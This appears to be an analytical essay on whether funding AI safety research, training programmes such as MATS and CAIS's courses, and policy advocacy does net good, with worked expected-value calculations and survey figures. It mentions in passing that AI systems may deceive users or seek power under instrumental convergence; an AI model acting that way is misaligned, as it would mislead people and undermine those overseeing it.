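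When a project is certain to do good but the amount is uncertain, research can help only in deciding whether it meets the funder's threshold or is better than another project. For example, if a project will certainly do between 50 and 150 units of good, no study could show that it is worse than doing nothing.

The gain of 30 units also depends on the study itself being harmless. If the study has a 30% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected loss is 30 units, which cancels the gain. Such harm is a real possibility in AI, where a study of how a model could become dangerous may also show developers how to make it more capable.

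The funder must still be able to act when the results arrive. If there is only a 60% chance of that, the expected benefit falls from 30 units to 18. Decision-makers must also follow the results. If they do so half the time and otherwise do nothing, 9 units remain, and a 9% chance that the study causes 100 units of harm would cancel them. Getting decision-makers to follow the results may be the hardest condition to meet in AI governance, where, according to Muehlhauser, private research on goals had rarely changed minds.

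Wishful thinking lowers the value further. Suppose the study approves 80% of good projects but also 60% of harmful ones, because its authors want to find things worth doing. It is then worth

*0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 10*

or a third as much as the unbiased study. And nobody has checked how often studies are right about the long-run future. If the original study's accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, acting on it is worth between −10 and +30 units.

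### Training multiplies what trainees do

Suppose a programme trains ten people, and each later carries out one project that does 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. If they pick good projects half the time, the programme's expected value is zero, just as if the funder had paid for the projects directly. If they pick good ones 55% of the time, it is

*10 × (0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100) = 100*

At 45%, it is −100. Training more people makes the total larger in either direction.

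Training therefore helps when the sign is unknown only if trainees will choose projects better than today's funders can. They might, because they will know more about how AI has developed. They could also drop projects that look doubtful. If each of the ten trainees identified harmful projects as accurately as the 80% study and dropped them, the programme would be worth 300 units. But this requires judging which projects help, which is a different skill from carrying them out.

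Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, gives the usual argument for training in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), which is that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety gets almost two careers' worth of work instead of one. Capacity-building includes courses, fellowships, events, student groups and anything else that brings people into the field or makes them more effective. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, about as much as Coefficient Giving reported spending on technical safety research that year.

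Bergal noted that this argument depends on how good the direct work is and on how easily people change careers, and she focused on careers. In 2023, the team surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of the 329 respondents, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers, a quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours.

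The survey is decent evidence that such programmes change careers, though it probably overstates how often. Some respondents came from capacity-building organisations and knew that a funder of those organisations was asking. The survey also mainly targeted people who had ended up in this work, so it would largely miss people whom the programmes put off, or who learned about powerful AI from them and went to build it. It offers no evidence that the respondents' later work did more good than harm.

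### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and runs training, commissioned models to compare seven programmes, several of them its own. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as useful for safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to stop people fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs.

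For each participant, the model calculates

*type of researcher × ability × ∫ (time on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt*

over the next 60 years. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. Relevance measures how useful the topic is compared with adversarial robustness. The benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

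CAIS gave a simplified example in which $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starts in two years and works for 58 years. The programme leads them to study adversarial robustness instead of something of no use to safety. Each participant adds an expected 0.02 × 58, or 1.16, research years, so the programme adds 11.6, or 58 per $1 million.

The full models gave these results.

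| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| CAIS's summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| A student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| A prize for detecting hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
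| A workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| A social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: one excellent scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| For comparison: one excellent PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

One year of the scientist's work counts as 84 because CAIS assumed that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant, then made small deductions for time and productivity. The social event is rated so cost-effective mainly because it cost about $15 per guest, but its result also implies that one evening at a conference adds about half a year of research per guest. A reader who examined the code found this surprising and asked where the assumed change in the guests' research had come from.

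Much of the input was guesswork. CAIS surveyed people who ran such programmes, then adjusted their answers for consistency and to reflect its own views. It acknowledged that most assumptions had received only brief thought. Switching between two plausible opinions about which research topics matter could change a result by a factor of a thousand.

When research happens matters almost as much. In its models, CAIS discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, on the grounds that early work shapes a young field. Work that starts eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much as work today. CAIS's estimate of the Atlas Fellowship's benefit fell from 3,100 research years to 43 after it adjusted for productivity, people leaving the field and this discount. Someone who thinks later research will be more useful, because researchers will have more advanced systems to study, would rank student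 programmes much higher.

CAIS published an estimate in which its own summer course, which it had already replaced, came out worse than paying a strong PhD student. This is slight evidence against Zhang's suspicion that organisations always reach conclusions that favour themselves, though the course's estimated benefit was still positive.

The models could hardly have produced any other result. The lowest relevance in the published examples is zero, so a graduate who goes on to make AI more dangerous counts the same as one who studies something harmless. A programme could score below zero only by drawing people away from better safety research. The models also ignore the work participants would have done outside AI safety, so a doctor who leaves public health to study AI safety counts as a pure gain.

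Adding a term for harm could change the results a great deal. In the simplified example, suppose one in five of the extra research years went into making AI more powerful, and each did four times as much harm as a year of safety research does good. The net benefit would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 4, or zero. CAIS's framework could represent this harm with a negative value for relevance, but somebody would have to decide which research deserves one. That is hard, as people still disagree about whether human feedback counts as safety research or as work that speeds up AI.

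### Where graduates go

MATS said it had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme. About 80% of its alumni were working directly on AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. One of these start-ups, Apollo Research, tests whether models deceive their users. Its chief executive told Bergal that Apollo would definitely not exist without MATS.

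Results vary between groups. Five months after the extension of its spring 2024 programme, MATS found that 61% of participants were working full-time on AI safety and 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do this and succeeded.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, shows strong links to those companies but doesn't show what graduates do there. MATS recorded 94% of respondents in the most recent group under AI safety organisations and 100% under leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap. Only 123 alumni answered, and MATS warned that they were disproportionately engaged and successful. It suggested treating the results as an upper bound on its impact.

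When respondents explained how MATS had helped them, they most often mentioned technical skill (32 mentions), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). These are all reasons to expect graduates to get jobs and do them well, but none suggests that graduates have become better at telling which projects help. Training would need to improve that judgment to answer Muehlhauser's doubt.

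In an earlier survey, from 2024, only 1.4% of MATS alumni said they worked on making AI more capable. Even these cases were hard to classify. Of the three alumni MATS listed under capabilities, one described the work as both alignment and pretraining (the main stage in building a large model) at Anthropic, another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and the third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety.

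In the discussion of Bergal's post, someone from MATS reported a newer ratio of eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities. If each person in capabilities does as much harm as a safety researcher does good, seven-eighths of the benefit remains. The net effect is negative only if each person in capabilities does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The person from MATS thought that one new safety researcher probably makes up for about 100 people working on capabilities.

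The reason is that safety is a much smaller field. Another commenter supposed that there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and that MATS adds 500 to each. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would then fall from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the graduates went into capabilities. This is a good argument if an extra safety researcher reduces risk by more than an extra capabilities researcher increases it. But the world could still be worse off at 7:1 if faster capabilities progress uses up time that safety research needs.

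These calculations also assume that the safety work helps. Muehlhauser was less worried about this assumption for technical research than for governance, so a programme for technical researchers is probably better than one for future lobbyists. If four of the eight safety graduates did good and the other four did equal harm, their effects would cancel out, and the ninth graduate's effect would determine whether the programme did net good or harm.

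A training programme has less effect, good or bad, if its participants would have entered the field without it, because it only brings their work forward. About 2,200 people applied for the roughly 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 programme, and applicants strong enough to get in have a good chance of finding another way into the field. Julian Hazell, who now works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a career grant and a fellowship had made him useful much sooner, but that he would probably have reached the field anyway.

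### The case for building capacity

Bostrom calls a consideration crucial if taking it into account would overturn a plan or greatly change its importance. In a 2014 talk, he argued that people who expect to discover more such considerations should avoid acting hastily, and should invest in analysis and in their capacity to act well later. In defence of longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that a donor who can't identify a good direct project can still fund research into which projects would be good, or save the money until people know more.

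History offers some support. The researcher Brian Tomasik imagined an effective altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons, but might still have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions would be valuable. That guess would have been broadly right about the next two centuries.

Recent supporters argue mostly from experience. Hazell, who according to Coefficient Giving has led investigations of grants for AI safety talent, said he would move a decent number of people from research and policy into capacity-building if he could, and that he had seen exciting results from projects he funded. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, thought MATS had been at least competitive with Redwood as a way of increasing technical safety research. Both know the field closely, but their opinions are not very independent, since Hazell works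 for the largest funder of such programmes and Redwood receives tens of millions of dollars from it.

Bergal acknowledged that capacity-building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, alienating people who might have been sympathetic, or giving influence to the wrong people, and named the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried as a substantial harm. Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist donor whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed amid fraud. Bergal's best guess was that capacity-building had still been very positive overall.

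One reader raised a larger possible harm, arguing that capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far if it is responsible for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Loosely speaking, all three companies grew out of earlier efforts to interest talented people in existential risk.

Habryka replied that anyone who counts the companies must count the benefits just as broadly. The same efforts created a movement that has long worried publicly about AI and that people now turn to for guidance. He thought these benefits might outweigh the acceleration, but found it plausible that they didn't. Bergal was more optimistic and argued that without the movement the world would have faced the same dangers slightly later and with less understanding. Bergal added that AI now attracts so much money and interest that training programmes can do little to speed it up further. That is a reasonable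 argument for funding them today, whether or not past efforts did more good than harm.

Habryka also expected some capacity-building programmes to be extremely good and others extremely bad, and thought he could predict which. His rough test was whether a programme puts people in positions that reward building more powerful AI or gaining power for themselves, or in positions that reward helping others understand the situation accurately. A funder could apply this test before making a grant, and it would count against programmes whose main achievement is getting graduates hired by AI companies.

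Corlouer reached a similar position in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another participant had suggested that capacity-building might be riskier than other AI safety work because it leads more people to act with limited information. Corlouer answered that capacity-building is not necessarily better than other work, but that forms of it with a low risk of backfiring could be promising, which would rule out careless expansion.

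### Whether learning first is safe

DiGiovanni argues that nobody can justify a view on the total consequences of any action, and he applies this unawareness argument to capacity-building too. He divides capacity-building into two kinds. High-footprint work visibly changes the world, for example by building a movement or gaining influence over how companies develop AI. Low-footprint work includes saving money, making a few connections with like-minded people, and doing research that is shared selectively.

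DiGiovanni's objection to the high-footprint kind is that nobody can tell whether an attempt to give good values more power in the far future will succeed. The outcome depends on many mechanisms, some too distant to forecast, and the attempt can backfire. For instance, warning people about powerful AI can make them want to build it. Even a successful attempt can do damage elsewhere. Helping the United States win an AI race might strengthen liberal democracy but also make it more likely that someone deploys AI that nobody can control. DiGiovanni accepts that Tomasik's altruist would have done well by promoting peace and reflection. But he thinks that success, which concerned human welfare on one planet over two hundred years, is only weak evidence about a future that may include digital minds and distant galaxies.

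Low-footprint work seems harder to object to, since learning something doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. But DiGiovanni rejects the reply that learning first keeps every option open, because time passes and people change. A donor who saves money may miss a project that could only have worked this year, and others may follow the donor's example. Someone who spends an evening studying whether a project is robust may become more attached to it and later attempt something worse than they otherwise would have.

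DiGiovanni argues that nobody can show these side effects are small once they include effects on the far future, though he expects readers to find them trivial next to the benefits of learning. For the study worth 30 units, this uncertainty matters only if the side effects could do more than 30 units of harm.

*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* defends learning with instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Knowledge is an obvious example, so it seems absurd to be clueless about whether to learn anything at all. This is a fair challenge to DiGiovanni's conclusion but a weaker defence of capacity-building, because something that is useful for almost any goal is also useful for bad ones. AI safety researchers, for example, usually cite instrumental convergence to explain why they fear that AI systems will seek power.

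*The Learning Trap*, a 2026 reply to the unawareness argument, uses a simulation to argue that waiting for justification can be a worse mistake than acting without it. Agents choose repeatedly among eleven options whose values they know only as ranges. One agent does nothing unless some option is clearly better than the safe choice. No option ever is, so the agent never acts or learns. Another picks at random among the options it can't rule out. After 100 rounds it has narrowed the eleven to fewer than two on average, and by the end to one. It still does well when most interventions are harmful and the evidence is much noisier.

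The simulation shows that being unable to compare options is no reason to favour inaction, and DiGiovanni would agree. But the simulated agents learn because acting gives them evidence of an option's value. A funder can see whether a law passed or a graduate found work, but not whether the far future improved. The agents can also recover from a bad choice, whereas some mistakes with AI might be permanent. The result therefore supports small, reversible trials with visible outcomes more than acting at random on a large scale.

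A donor who accepts DiGiovanni's argument can't tell whether research will help or harm, and the same is true of direct work. A donor who rejects it has good reason to treat a careful study as much safer than a campaign. A movement that trains thousands of people is closer in risk to the campaign than to the study.

### Advocacy and the cost of waiting

In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (May 2025), Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that the time for more research had passed. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and wanted to reverse the ratio. He thought the main problem was companies' incentives, which people already understood well and which only political effort would change.

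In response to Muehlhauser's doubts, Green-Lowe argued that radical uncertainty was appropriate only at the start of a field, and that Muehlhauser's tentative support for some policies in 2023 was now too cautious. Green-Lowe favored modest policies that would require a company to check with someone else, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a model that cost billions. He thought anyone who still doubted that such rules would help should name a specific harm that might outweigh the benefit.

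He considered several candidates himself. Companies threaten to leave the United States, but they already pay a great deal to stay in places like Silicon Valley. An audit costing $1 million would not drive out a company that spends $1 billion on computing. Modest rules would not lead to a government takeover either, since the courts and public opinion had stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, during a war. Some readers replied that investment could move abroad even if offices stayed, and that American cloud companies might start offering Chinese models.

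This is the kind of work Muehlhauser said was missing. Green-Lowe took a policy, listed the ways it could backfire and gave evidence about each, so his case for advocacy is also research. It makes a positive sign much more plausible for light rules, such as audits and whistleblower protection, than for a strict licensing system.

His calculation is less persuasive. He valued a life at $1 million, so a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion, compared with costs of about $1 billion a year to companies and $60 million to the government. Like the standard calculation for extinction risk, his omits the chance that an intervention makes the disaster more likely. If a law lowered that risk by 0.1 percentage points in one way and raised it by 0.101 points in another, the net loss would be $10 billion, before counting the costs of the law itself.

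Advocacy can also damage later advocacy. One reader argued that safety advocates had taken their proposals to the Biden administration, and that its adoption of some of them was enough to create lasting Republican opposition. Green-Lowe doubted that the opposition was so deep, but agreed that advocates had been wrong to push for an executive order without support from both parties. Bipartisan advocacy removes one common way for a campaign to backfire, but his conclusion that it is harmless is too strong, because a bad law can have sponsors from both parties.

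*An Activist View of AI Governance*, his overview of the series, describes its opening post as partly a fundraiser for his organisation. Researchers likewise have an incentive to conclude that the world needs more research. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a similar case with a later estimate of about 3.6 researchers per advocate. It adds that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned a takeover. These figures show that advocates are scarce, but that is a reason to hire more only if the policies advocates promote would help.

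Fast progress in AI strengthens Green-Lowe's argument about timing. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long it would take a skilled person. It has found that the length of task at which models succeed half the time doubles within months. If that length doubles every three and a half months, for example, it grows more than tenfold during a one-year study and by about 70% during a 12-week training programme.

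Research results can therefore be out of date by the time they arrive, and slow training loses most of its value. CAIS discounts research by 20% a year, so research starting in eight years is worth about a sixth as much as research today. At 50% a year, it would be worth 1/256 as much. One reader of Bergal's post guessed that half the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Bergal replied that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved, but conceded that short timelines count somewhat against programmes for high school students. People working in policy and communication probably have less need to outperform AI at research.

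Better AI may also speed up the studies. But METR mostly measures tasks with checkable answers, and judging whether a policy improves the long-run future is not that kind of task.

How much urgency matters depends on the odds a funder starts with. In the table of odds above, a funder at 50% should still study the project first, even with only a small chance of being able to act afterwards. A funder at 60% should act now if that chance is below half, and one at 70% should act now if it is below 80%. Green-Lowe was confident enough in his policies that waiting looked very harmful. When Muehlhauser named 12 policies in 2023 that he expected to do more good than harm, he too had moved to higher odds, but he gave no probabilities to show how high.
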